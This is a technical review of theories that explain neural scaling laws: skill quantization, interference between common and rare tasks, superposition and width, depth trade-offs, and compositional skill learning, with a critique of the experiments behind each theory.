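The quantization model assumes that networks learn each skill abruptly. Nam and colleagues built a model of the parity dataset in which abrupt learning results from the way weights multiply each other in a layered network. They defined one function for each skill. The function equals the correct parity, 1 or -1, on that skill's inputs and 0 on all others. The model's output is the sum of these functions, each multiplied by two weights, a_k and b_k, which stand in for two layers of a network. The model has fully learned skill k when the product of its two weights, R, reaches a target value S.

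Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. While both are close to zero, neither moves much, but as one grows it speeds up the other. If the two start out equal, their product changes at the rate

dR/dt = 2 × eta × p_k × R × (S - R)

where eta is the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve, with a plateau followed by a fast rise that levels off at S. From a starting value R_0, the product reaches half of S at time

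t = ln(S/R_0 - 1) / (2 × eta × p_k × S)

This time is inversely proportional to the use frequency, as Michaud and colleagues assumed for training steps.

If a single weight replaced the product, R would rise fastest at the start, with no plateau. The average loss would still have the same exponent, because the time to learn skill k would still be proportional to 1/p_k. Loss can therefore follow a power law in training time whether the individual skills are learned abruptly or gradually.

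Nam and colleagues gave their model the skill functions, whereas a network has to discover them. To correct for this, they first trained a network with one hidden layer on a single skill. It needed about 800 examples and 4 hidden units, and learned 22 times more slowly than the model. The 800 examples correspond to the threshold tau, and the 4 units correspond to the capacity C. With these numbers fixed, the model predicted fairly well the training time, amount of data or width at which each skill would appear in networks trained on five skills at once. In a transformer trained on five such skills, the time each skill took to reach 5% of its full strength was also close to inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

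Networks still took longer than the model to finish learning a skill, because several hidden units contribute to it and each grows at its own speed. The model also predicts that a skill is partly learned when examples run short, reaching 29% of full strength with 400 of the 800 examples, for instance, but networks changed more abruptly. Small networks sometimes used their units for a rare skill instead of a common one, so networks only tend to learn skills in order of frequency. All five skills were parities of three bits and therefore about equally hard, so it is unsurprising that one set of resource requirements fitted them all. Natural skills may differ much more in difficulty.

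Other models also have multiplied weights. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that when weights are near zero, as they are at the start of training, many kinds of layer take a common form whose leading term contains weights only in multiplied pairs. For a hidden unit, each pair is an incoming weight and the outgoing weight. The theorem covers any layer made of interchangeable units, such as the hidden units of a simple network or the heads of an attention layer, provided that the units are smooth and that a unit's gradient is zero when its own weights are zero.

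In the solvable cases, the data splits into modes that don't mix. Their strengths follow the Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use for competing species. Each mode grows in proportion to its current size until competition limits it, and the modes switch on one after another. Smaller starting weights spread these steps further apart. When there are too many modes to distinguish, the steps merge into a power law in training time.

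Nam and colleagues' formula shows how quickly this merging happens. At alpha = 0.4, the most common skill is 2.6 times as frequent as the second, so their steps are fairly easy to tell apart. The tenth skill is only 14% more frequent than the eleventh, so unless the starting weights are extremely small, the network starts learning the eleventh before it has finished learning the tenth.

Ziyin and colleagues' result explains power laws within a single training run, and they explicitly set aside the effect of model size. It therefore supports the stepwise learning in the quantization model but not that model's assumption that larger networks hold more quanta. The result also requires smooth units, so it doesn't cover the ReLU units used in the original parity experiment.

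### Steps in what the data can reveal

Nguyen and Barbier derived their steps from what the best possible learner could recover from the data, so the steps don't depend on any training process. Since the weights of their teacher's features fall as i^-q, the error from missing feature i falls as i^(-2q). If 2q = alpha + 1, their exponent for data becomes alpha/(alpha+1). In their experiments, the error of trained networks also fell as width^-alpha until the width reached the number of learnable features. Both of Michaud and colleagues' relations therefore appear in a theory that doesn't assume a threshold number of examples per feature.

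In this theory, however, each feature is learned gradually. After it becomes learnable, it still contributes an error of about d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n here is the number of examples. While features are still becoming learnable, the errors from the learned features add up to roughly as much as the error from the missing ones. More data therefore helps about equally by adding features and by making the existing ones more accurate.

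The theory has limits. In its simplest version, with a single feature, ReLU units have no threshold. The simulations of the best possible learner also began with the learnable features set to their true values, so they confirm the predicted accuracy of those features but don't test how many features can be learned from the data.

With a second hidden layer, the learner recovers nothing until the number of examples, n, is comparable to d times the width of the first layer. The first layer and the strongest second-layer features then become learnable in a single jump, after which the error falls as 1/n, however quickly the features' weights decline. The remaining second-layer features still become learnable one after another, but they no longer affect the exponent.

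## Why larger networks keep rare features that smaller ones lose

The quantization model assumes that a network has room for a limited number of quanta and learns the most frequently used ones first. It doesn't explain why a small network couldn't learn a rare skill given enough training. The skill might need little room, and a long training run includes thousands of examples of it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that the small network learns something from each example, but that training on common material undoes it before the next one.

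### Loss that more data cannot recover

Huang and colleagues divide a large model's advantage over a smaller one into the part the smaller model could recover by training on more data and the part that would remain even with infinite data. They compare the smaller model with a compute-optimal large model, which splits its computing power between parameters and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. If the smaller model's loss would still be higher with infinite data, only a larger model can close the gap.

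To argue that such gaps exist, they compare two exponents for model size, 0.34 for compute-optimal loss and 0.46 for infinite-data loss. The 0.46 appears to be a mix-up. In Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, that number describes how the best model size grows with computing power, not how loss falls. Under their joint law, the two exponents are in fact equal. Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so at the optimum a small shift from data to parameters must leave the loss unchanged. This requires

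alpha × A/N^alpha = beta × B/D^beta

The data term is therefore alpha/beta times the parameter term, and the compute-optimal excess loss is

L - E = (1 + alpha/beta) × A/N^alpha

With infinite data, only A/N^alpha remains. Both losses fall with the exponent alpha, and they differ by a constant factor of about 2.

The conclusion survives, but it rests on that constant. A model with N_s parameters and infinite data stays behind a compute-optimal model with N_l parameters if

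N_l / N_s > (1 + alpha/beta)^(1/alpha)

| Fit | alpha | beta | 1 + alpha/beta | Size ratio beyond which more data cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 2.19 | 10.1 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 1.95 | 6.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published exponents; neither paper states them. They imply that a model roughly 7 to 10 times smaller never catches up. For instance, a smaller model would need at least 7 billion parameters on the original fit, or 10 billion on the refit, to match a compute-optimal model with 70 billion. If the large model trains beyond its compute-optimal point, the ratio between its size and that of the smallest model that can match it shrinks towards 1.

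These ratios are rough because they extend fitted curves to infinite data, and Huang and colleagues note that the power law may not hold that far. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the joint law makes systematic errors for models trained on very little or very much data for their size. They raise the sum of its two power-law terms to a further power, which leaves the formula for the ratio unchanged but changes the fitted alpha and beta. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for alternative fits on four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. Fits at least as good as the standard one gave estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146 for the computing power needed to reach a given loss far beyond the range of the data.

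We also can't tell from the joint law what the unrecoverable loss consists of. A small network that fits every input a little too coarsely would also never catch up with a larger one, even if it had every skill the larger one has. To connect the gap to rare tasks, Huang and colleagues needed a model with separate tasks.

### Ranking features by utility

The toy model has 32 linear regression tasks. Every input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task has its own features, which are the directions in input space that its answer depends on. A feature's strength is the variance it contributes to the correct answer. Within a task, the strength of the j-th strongest feature is proportional to j^-2, and task frequencies also follow a power law. A linear layer shared by all the tasks compresses the input to N numbers, and a separate output layer for each task computes the answer from them.

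If the shared layer drops a feature, the network loses that feature's strength every time the task comes up. The average cost is

utility = task frequency × feature strength

A network of width N can capture N perpendicular directions, so the best one keeps the N features with the highest utility. Its loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it drops.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A network of width 4 therefore uses all its dimensions for the common task, even though a single dimension would capture more than half of the rare one. A network of width 5 also keeps the rare task's strongest feature. Width 4 would be enough if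 the rare task's share rose from 5% to 6%, because its strongest feature would then narrowly displace the common task's fourth. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a desired task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model.

Competition from other tasks keeps the small network from learning the rare one well. In the main experiments, five features carry 90% of any task's signal, so a network of width 8 could learn the rarest task well if it trained on that task alone.

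Here a network learns a task one feature at a time, and the main feature of a rare task can outrank a minor feature of a common one. In the quantization model, by contrast, a network learns each skill all at once.

Trained networks followed the ranking closely. When Huang and colleagues gave each task a single feature, a network of width N learned the N most common tasks, as predicted, to within the spacing of the widths they tested. When they made the rarer tasks more complex by spreading each one's signal over more features, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. Even after a million training steps, ten times the usual number, tasks that ranked too low for a network's width still had about the loss of a constant guess.

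The toy model probably exaggerates how many dimensions rare features need. All 1,024 input numbers vary on every example, so no feature is ever absent, and the network gains nothing from superposition. Each feature takes up a whole dimension, whereas rare features in a language model can share dimensions.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the best possible network, but gradient descent has to find that network from data in which some tasks are rare. In one experiment, the rarest task made up only 0.25% of the examples. Huang and colleagues explain how width helps in terms of the common tasks' gradients. A common task changes the shared layer only through the part of its signal that the layer doesn't yet capture. If delta is the total uncaptured signal of the common tasks, their combined gradient is at most proportional to the square root of delta. A wide network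 can bring delta close to zero. The common tasks then hardly move the weights, so the network can retain what it learns from rare examples.

This limit doesn't explain by itself why narrow networks fail. A narrow network that has settled on the best features for its common tasks also has an average common-task gradient of zero, no matter how much signal it is missing. The difference appears when a rare example disturbs the network. Suppose the example tilts the least useful direction in the shared layer by an angle theta towards the rare feature. Let u_N be the utility of the common feature in that direction and u_r the utility of the rare one. The tilt changes the loss by

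(u_N - u_r) × sin^2(theta)

If u_N is larger than u_r, the tilt raises the loss and later updates rotate the direction back. If u_r is larger, the tilt lowers the loss and keeps growing. Extra width helps by lowering u_N. In the two-task example, u_N falls from 0.059 at width 4 to 0.038 at width 5 while u_r stays at 0.05, so the tilt keeps growing only at width 5.

When a single unit is trained on two tasks, each step on the common task multiplies a small tilt toward the rare task by about 1 - 2 × eta, where eta is the learning rate. After G such steps, a fraction of about e^(-2 × eta × G) is left. At a learning rate of 0.01, 100 common steps leave about 14% of what the unit learned from a rare example. In a simulation where the rare task made up 10% of examples, a single unit ended up serving the common task. With two units, each specialized in one task, and the network retained the rare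 one.

To isolate forgetting, Huang and colleagues varied the gap between rare examples while keeping their overall frequency the same. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch. After the longest gap, a task with a frequency of 0.06% would fill about 390 of the batch's 512 places. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each of these batches but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough for later batches to add to. By the end of training, longer gaps had reduced the rare-task signal at every width, but far more steeply in narrow networks. The common tasks were largely unaffected.

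Longer gaps may also have done harm by concentrating the rare examples in fewer batches. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that limits how far the weights move in one step, and capped the size of the gradient. A network therefore learns less from one batch with 390 rare examples than from 390 batches with one each, even if it forgets nothing. This could explain part of the decline at every width, but not the loss of signal between injections, which Huang and colleagues observed directly.

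### Two invented tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained five language models with the open OLMo design on Dolma, a public text collection. The models had nominal sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters and trained for about 50,000 steps, on up to 210 billion tokens. They differed mostly in width, which ranged from 64 to 4,096. The smallest model had 8 layers and the others had 16.

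They added examples of two tasks to this text, both unlikely to appear in ordinary writing. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model reads two of these tokens and predicts one of two labels, depending on whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, it predicts the token whose value is the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The models trained on half of the 10,000 pairs in each task. Memorizing those pairs doesn't give the answers to the other half, so accuracy on the unseen pairs shows whether a model has learned the hidden values.

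The comparison task's frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Even at one per batch, a model trains on about 50,000 examples, with each training pair appearing about ten times, so the task is rare only relative to the rest of the text.

Larger models learned the tasks from examples that appeared too rarely for smaller ones to learn from, and they did well on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs. On modular addition, only larger models with frequent examples generalized. They did so by grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the rule much later. Huang and colleagues also delivered the same number of comparison examples in bursts. Short gaps between bursts made almost no difference, but longer ones, up to 100 batches, left the models with a higher loss on the task.

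The small models probably did not fail the comparison task because they had too little training text. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit puts the compute-optimal ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 20-million-parameter model trained on more than 7,000 tokens per parameter.

### New abilities and faster learning

The best evidence that larger models learn *more* comes from plotting loss on the comparison task against loss on ordinary text. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of every size followed roughly the same curve. Models with the same loss on ordinary text were about equally good at comparison, so the larger ones were only learning faster.

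At one example per batch, the smaller models diverged from the shared curve one after another, and their comparison loss levelled off at different values. The larger models reached a lower comparison loss than the smaller ones, both at the same loss on ordinary text and with the same amount of compute. Faster learning in general would not explain this pattern, because it would improve both losses together.

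A plateau within 50,000 steps might still end later, as it does when a network groks. The million-step runs make a permanent failure more plausible, but they used the toy model.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the features themselves. In a model that had succeeded at the comparison task, they searched for a direction that encodes a token's hidden value. They swapped the activations along each candidate direction between two inputs and checked whether the answer changed as if the values had been swapped. For one direction in the first layer, it did so 96% of the time. They also measured how accurately a linear readout could recover the order of the 100 tokens from each model's activations. For modular addition, they looked for Fourier modes, waves across the 100 values, which networks are known to use for this task. On both tasks, larger models had stronger features, and models with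 stronger features were more accurate on unseen pairs.

These measurements are weaker evidence than they may seem that larger models learn more features. The test across model sizes used about ten comparison examples per batch, which is within the range where all sizes followed the same curve. It therefore shows that larger models learn the same token order sooner. For modular addition, the count adds up the waves in every layer, so a wave present in ten layers counts ten times. The smallest model also has half as many layers as the others, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more distinct waves. Still, the small models' failure to generalize on modular addition suggests that they lacked a working set of waves when training ended.

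### Gradients inside the language models

Huang and colleagues looked for gradient interference by inserting 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients and computed the comparison task's overall gradient for those neurons. They then measured the cosine similarity between this gradient and the gradient from ordinary text, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.

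On batches with comparison examples, the full gradient's similarity to the task direction was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the smallest of the three models, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. The larger models also kept more of what they had learned between injections.

The gradients fit the account, but they don't test its central step. In the toy model, common tasks stop overwriting rare ones because their gradients become weaker, and cosine similarity ignores a gradient's strength. The similarity would shrink with width anyway, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in spaces with more dimensions. A first-layer neuron has 2,048 incoming weights in the 1-billion-parameter model and 192 in the 20-million-parameter one. The small model's average similarity of +0.10 also means that ordinary text pushed it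 slightly towards the comparison task, so any harm must come from fluctuations around that average.

An intervention would be more convincing. Some multi-task learning methods remove the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's. If a small model learned the rare task when trained with such a method, interference would be the likely cause of the original failure. Huang and colleagues cite these methods but don't report this experiment.

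Huang and colleagues' language-model evidence comes from two artificial tasks, with no model above 4 billion parameters. They varied how often the tasks appeared but not how complex they were, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define, and they did not test more extreme frequencies. All five models used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have suited some sizes better than others. They describe their account as complementary to explanations based on what a network can represent or how efficiently it learns from each example, and they expect a full explanation of scaling to need all three.

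## How wider networks represent the same features with less interference

In Huang and colleagues' toy network, each feature takes up a whole dimension, so a narrow network has to drop some. Liu and colleagues argue that when features share dimensions through superposition, a wider network represents the same features with less overlap, and that its loss falls as 1/m, where m is the width.

### A toy model with adjustable superposition

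Liu and colleagues slightly modified the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to produce the pentagon. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is present with probability p_i, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is present per input. The network compresses the input to a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

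h = sum of x_i W_i over all i

y_i = ReLU(W_i · h + b_i)

W_i is the direction the network assigns to feature i, and b_i is a learned constant called the bias. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over the features. Most experiments used 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100.

How much superposition such a network learns normally depends on the data. To control it separately, Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay, a term that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Strong decay shrinks the directions of rare features to zero, because these features don't reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinkage. Negative decay pushes the length of every direction towards 1, so even rare features are represented. The network represented about m features under strong decay, which is called weak superposition, and all n under small or negative decay, which is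 called strong superposition.

### Weak superposition: width adds features

Suppose the network represents the m most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. Each ignored feature costs its mean squared strength, 4/3, whenever it is present, so

L ≈ 4/3 × (sum of p_i over all i > m)

If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as i^-c, with c above 1 and n much larger than m, the loss is proportional to m^-(c-1). This is the same sum as for unlearned quanta, with width in place of the number of quanta. A wider network represents features that a narrower one lacks, and the exponent depends on how often those features occur.

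The trained toy models followed this formula closely. When Liu and colleagues used frequencies that fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss in the weak regime no longer followed a power law. A theory based on weak superposition therefore has to assume a power law in the data.

### Strong superposition: width reduces overlap

In the strong regime, the loss comes from overlap between directions. Take two unit vectors that point in random directions in m dimensions, and rotate the axes until the second vector lies along the first axis. The overlap of the two vectors, their dot product, is now just the first coordinate of the first vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they are all equal on average. So

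mean squared overlap = 1/m

This is 0.001 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00025 at 4,000. The typical overlap is the square root, or about 0.032 and 0.016.

Training can hardly improve on this average. The Welch bound states that among n unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(n - m) / (m × (n - 1))

and the average squared overlap has the same lower limit. For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions the limit is 0.00098, only 2% below the value for random directions. Training can still make the overlaps more equal, so that no two features collide badly. In the trained toy models, the directions of the more frequent features had a mean squared overlap of about 1/m, with less variation than random directions would have.

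Suppose only feature j is present, with strength v. Before the bias and ReLU are applied, the network's output for every other feature i is v × (W_i · W_j), when it should be 0. The squares of these errors add up to about v² × n/m, which is more than the loss of v² from ignoring feature j altogether. Strong superposition therefore works only because a negative bias and the ReLU turn small false outputs into zeros.

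In a network of width m, each overlap equals z/√m, where the distribution of z hardly depends on m. With each bias written as -β/√m, a false reading is ReLU(vz - β)/√m, and the bias lowers the correct reading by β/√m. All the errors are proportional to 1/√m, so the loss is proportional to 1/m. The best β depends on the number of features but not on the width, so doubling the width halves the loss.

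This argument assumes random directions and one feature at a time. Liu and colleagues could not solve for the weights that training finds, so they relied on experiments. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for power-law frequencies and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linear ones. The losses were also much lower than under weak superposition. The power-law frequencies fell as i^-1.2, and under the formula for weak superposition, doubling the width would then remove only 13% of the loss.

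The exponent does depend on the frequencies if they fall steeply enough. In the trained toy models, the features formed two groups. The more frequent features had vectors longer than 1, and the rest had shorter vectors. The first group had at most about m²/2 members, which is close to m(m+1)/2, the largest number of directions that can all overlap equally. The features in the second group overlapped heavily.

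Liu and colleagues conjecture that when feature frequencies fall steeply with rank, nearly all the loss comes from the squeezed features. Adding up the frequencies beyond rank m²/2 gives a loss proportional to m^(-2(c-1)). For large c, the measured exponents rose above 1 and were close to 2(c-1). At c = 1.2 the formula would give an exponent of 0.4, but the measured exponent was 1.0, so the formula can only apply when frequencies fall steeply.

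The limit of m²/2 also blurs the distinction between more features and cleaner ones. Doubling the width quadruples the number of features that can have well-separated directions, so some rare features go from barely readable to clearly readable. A model of width 1,000 has room for about 500,000 such directions, ten times as many as a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs. If language has many millions of features, even very wide models would leave some of them without well-separated directions.

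Interference also depends on how many features are present at once. With k other features present, each at strength 1, a typical false reading before the bias is added is about √(k/m), because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. For k = 20 and m = 1,000, this is 0.14. If all the overlaps have the same sign, they add up to k/√m, or 0.63. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a proof that a single linear readout needs a width nearly proportional to k² to work for every combination of k features. The 1/m law describes the average loss, so it doesn't guarantee accurate readings on inputs with many features.

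### The test on open language models

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the language-model head, a matrix with one row per token. The dot product of each row with the final hidden vector gives that token's score. They treated the tokens as the features and the rows as their directions.

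In every model they examined, the vocabulary was much larger than the width and all the rows had lengths clearly above zero, so they concluded that language models are in the strong regime. But when there are more rows than dimensions, some rows must overlap unless many are zero, and a zero row would give its token the same score in every context. The observation therefore shows little about features in the rest of the network.

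The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the measurements were scattered and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. They also counted token frequencies in four text collections and found c close to 1. With c = 1 and 50,000 tokens, the weak-regime formula predicts that widening a model from m = 1,000 to m = 4,000 removes about a third of the width-related loss, whereas the 1/m law predicts three quarters.

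They then measured each model's loss on the four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L_0

with the same C and a for all the models and a separate L_0 for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to 1, although 1 is slightly more than two standard errors away.

Comparing this with ordinary scaling laws requires converting width, m, into parameter count, N. In the Chinchilla models, N grows as m^2.52, so a loss that falls as m^-0.91 falls as N^-0.36. That exponent is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 and Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted 0.35. An exact 1/m law would give 0.40. Liu and colleagues converted the refitted value back to width and got an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

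The toy model uses squared error, whereas language models are trained on the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. Liu and colleagues show that when overlaps are small, the part of this loss that depends on width is also proportional to the squared overlaps. Their calculation assumes that the final hidden vector points exactly along the correct token's row, so it leaves out any errors the layers make in predicting the next token.

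### Why the fit does not identify the mechanism

Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats tokens as the basic features and examines only the head. Language models also need features that are not tokens, such as whether a passage is in French, and they compute and store these in intermediate layers that Liu and colleagues did not measure. Those features could be quite different from tokens in number and frequency. The 1/m prediction also assumes that directions spread out roughly evenly, and the toy model's results depart from the prediction when feature frequencies fall off steeply.

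Depth also complicates the comparison, because wider models in these families usually have more layers, so a fit against width alone includes any improvement from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers adds its own loss. They argue that in a well-proportioned model this loss should be similar in size to the loss from limited width, so the total would still fall roughly as 1/m. If so, the measured exponent is consistent with their theory but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced interference.

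Shi and colleagues think the matching exponent justifies testing whether interference predicts how loss changes with deliberate changes to width or the feature statistics. The closest intervention Liu and colleagues cite is nGPT, a transformer design that keeps hidden vectors and weight rows at unit length. It performs better than the standard design, as they would expect if superposition helps. However, the constraint may improve training for other reasons, and they suspect it changes the scaling law's constants more than its exponent.

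### Fixed exponents and the contribution of depth

Liu and Gore, who argue that data and architecture change the constants in scaling laws but not the exponents, include depth explicitly. They write the loss of a model with width m and ℓ layers as

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The c_m/m term is the loss from interference. They attribute the c_ℓ/ℓ term to layers that make similar corrections with partly independent errors, which average out as layers are added.

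The exponent for parameters follows from choosing the best proportions. Since N is about 12m²ℓ, minimizing c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ at a fixed N gives

m/ℓ = c_m / (2 × c_ℓ)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same at every size, so both grow as N^(1/3), and the combined loss from them falls as N^(-1/3). For the Chinchilla models, Liu and Gore estimate a best ratio of about 64, but ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the excess loss by less than 5%. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape has little effect.

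The formula also implies a limited role for interference. With an optimal split of computing power, the training, width and depth terms are in the proportion 3:2:1. Interference, the width term, would then account for a third of the excess loss, and unfinished training for half.

Liu and Gore present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs further testing. Their width and depth fits for Pythia use only the six largest models, and they call this evidence less conclusive than the evidence on training time. For Chinchilla, they exclude models with too little training data, because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. In the Farseer models, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so those results cannot separate the width term from the depth term. The Chinchilla fits therefore provide most of the evidence for a separate 1/m term.

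### Gradient superposition

A developer can't choose a model's shape from a width law alone, because at a fixed number of parameters a wider model must have fewer layers. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure of overlap that applies to a whole network. Their "gradient superposition" uses the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, so it is unrelated to gradient interference between tasks, which concerns weight updates.

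For each pair of inputs i and j, they compute G_ij, the average dot product between the output's responses to a small change in each. They summarize these numbers as

F = √(sum of G_ij² over all i and j)

F is large when the network responds strongly to its inputs or when many inputs push the output in the same direction. In the toy autoencoder, these responses consist of the overlaps W_i · W_j, so F is related to interference.

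Sun and colleagues trained byte-level language models, whose vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, in 152 shapes and with budgets from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. At every budget of 10 million or more, shapes with lower loss also had lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were -0.19 and -0.06. Sun and colleagues suggest that a network with a good shape amplifies errors less as they pass through it.

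They proved this mechanism only for linear regression, where fitted noise adds equally to a model's error and to F. In language models, F could also be low because the responses are weak, whether or not they overlap. In an experiment with 1,000 features in two dimensions, loss and F rose and fell together as the training set grew. But with the largest training set, the network did slightly worse than a constant guess, which has an F of zero, so its low F is not evidence of cleaner features. Among the best shapes at each budget, parameter count predicted loss better than F did.

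Sun and colleagues' results on network shape conflict with a fixed ratio of width to depth. The best depth grew as N^0.46, which implies that the best width grew as N^0.27. With ten times the parameters, depth would increase by a factor of 2.9 and width by 1.9, whereas Liu and Gore predict a factor of 2.2 for both. If interference does fall as 1/m, the depth term would fall only as about ℓ^-0.6. The disagreement is not decisive, because the models were small, they shared one training recipe, and shapes with equal numbers of parameters used different amounts of compute.

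### Where the scaling should stop, and what would refute the theory

The Welch bound suggests how the 1/m law should end. With 50,000 features, the bound is 10% below 1/m at a width of 5,000, half of 1/m at 25,000, and zero at 50,000, where every feature can have its own perpendicular direction. The width-related loss should therefore begin to fall faster than a power law and then disappear, leaving the losses from depth and training.

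Liu and colleagues expect the scaling law to end when width reaches the vocabulary size, if tokens are the features. They add that language may contain more independent features than its vocabulary has tokens, in which case the law would continue to larger widths. Nobody knows how many independent features language contains, so without the assumption about tokens the theory doesn't predict a definite width at which the law ends.

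Byte-level models could test, with little compute, the assumption that tokens are the features that matter. There are only 256 byte values, so under this assumption interference should vanish at a width of 256. Since N is about 12m²ℓ, the best 50-million-parameter shape in Sun and colleagues' experiments, with 40 layers, would be about 320 wide, already above 256. Their fits don't separate the loss due to limited width from the loss due to limited depth, but an experiment that varied only width could. If the width-related loss kept falling smoothly past 256, the assumption would be wrong.

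The theory as a whole makes the stronger prediction that, with depth fixed and training long enough, doubling the width should halve the width-related loss. The exponent should also stay near 1 if feature frequencies change, as long as they don't fall too steeply. If the exponent instead followed c - 1, wider models would be representing more features, as in the weak regime. The most direct test would be to change the overlaps while holding width fixed. If the mean squared overlap rose and the loss didn't, interference could not explain why narrow models do worse.

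## Whether scale builds more abstract features from simpler ones

A wider network could represent its features with less overlap without forming more abstract ones. The claim that scale also produces more abstract features rests on three premises: real data are compositional, meaning that large patterns consist of smaller ones; networks exploit this by building high-level features from low-level ones; and networks with more capacity, more layers or more data can take this process further.

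Evidence from vision networks supports the first two premises. Units near the input detect edges, later ones detect curves and object parts, and the car neuron in InceptionV1 combines window and wheel detectors. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, describe pictures similarly, with edges making up eyes and mouths, which in turn make up a face. But these observations compare layers within a single network, so they don't test the third premise, which is about networks of different sizes or with different amounts of training data.

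A feature can be hard to build without being rare. In the quantization model, networks learn skills in order of use frequency, because the skills are all about equally hard. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to this picture. Their example is a network that has to compute x^8 on every input. The skill could not be more common, but learning to square a number and then squaring three times may be much easier than learning the eighth power directly. They approximate the learning time as

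time to learn a skill ∝ conditional complexity / use frequency

where conditional complexity measures how hard the skill is for a network that already has certain others. Learning to square lowers the conditional complexity of x^8 but leaves its frequency unchanged.

### Skills that depend on other skills

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extends the multitask parity experiment so that some skills build on others. In this version, called compositional multitask sparse parity, an input can select several subtasks at once, and the answer is the parity of all the bits in those subtasks. With four subtasks of four bits each, the composite task is a parity of 16 bits. Parities get exponentially harder to learn as the number of bits grows, but a network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine their four outputs.

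Of 40 networks trained on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite one, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within the same limit. The composite task was five times as common in their data, so rarity can't explain the failure.

These networks had two hidden layers. Of 40 networks with one hidden layer, 19 learned the composite task, and they took much longer. A control experiment suggested that having fewer parameters was not the only reason. The second layer probably helps because the first computes the small parities and the second combines them. However, single-layer networks also benefited from training on the simple tasks, so composition across layers cannot be the whole explanation. All hidden layers were 128 units wide, so the experiment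 tests the effects of training data and depth but not width. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that real tasks show effects this strong.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with 50 hidden units on three parity tasks at once, all equally often. The first task used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. The network began to learn the third as soon as it had finished the other two. This order could simply mean that four bits are harder than two, so the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits. The network learned this new task much later, which suggests that it had been reusing the first two parities to learn the original one.

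Even when tasks are hierarchical, the mix of training data can determine whether a network builds on simpler skills or learns the harder tasks directly. Minniti and colleagues arranged parity tasks in a tree, where each child task combines the output of its parent with a parity of its own. When the child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, networks learned most of the children first, apparently without building on the parents.

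Minniti and colleagues also show how a hierarchy could produce the power law in use frequencies that the quantization model assumes. Simple skills can combine in many ways, so each successive level has more skills, and each skill is useful less often. If each level has ten times as many skills as the one before, and each skill is used a twenty-fifth as often, then the frequency of the k-th most used skill falls roughly as k^-1.4, which is the model's law for alpha = 0.4.

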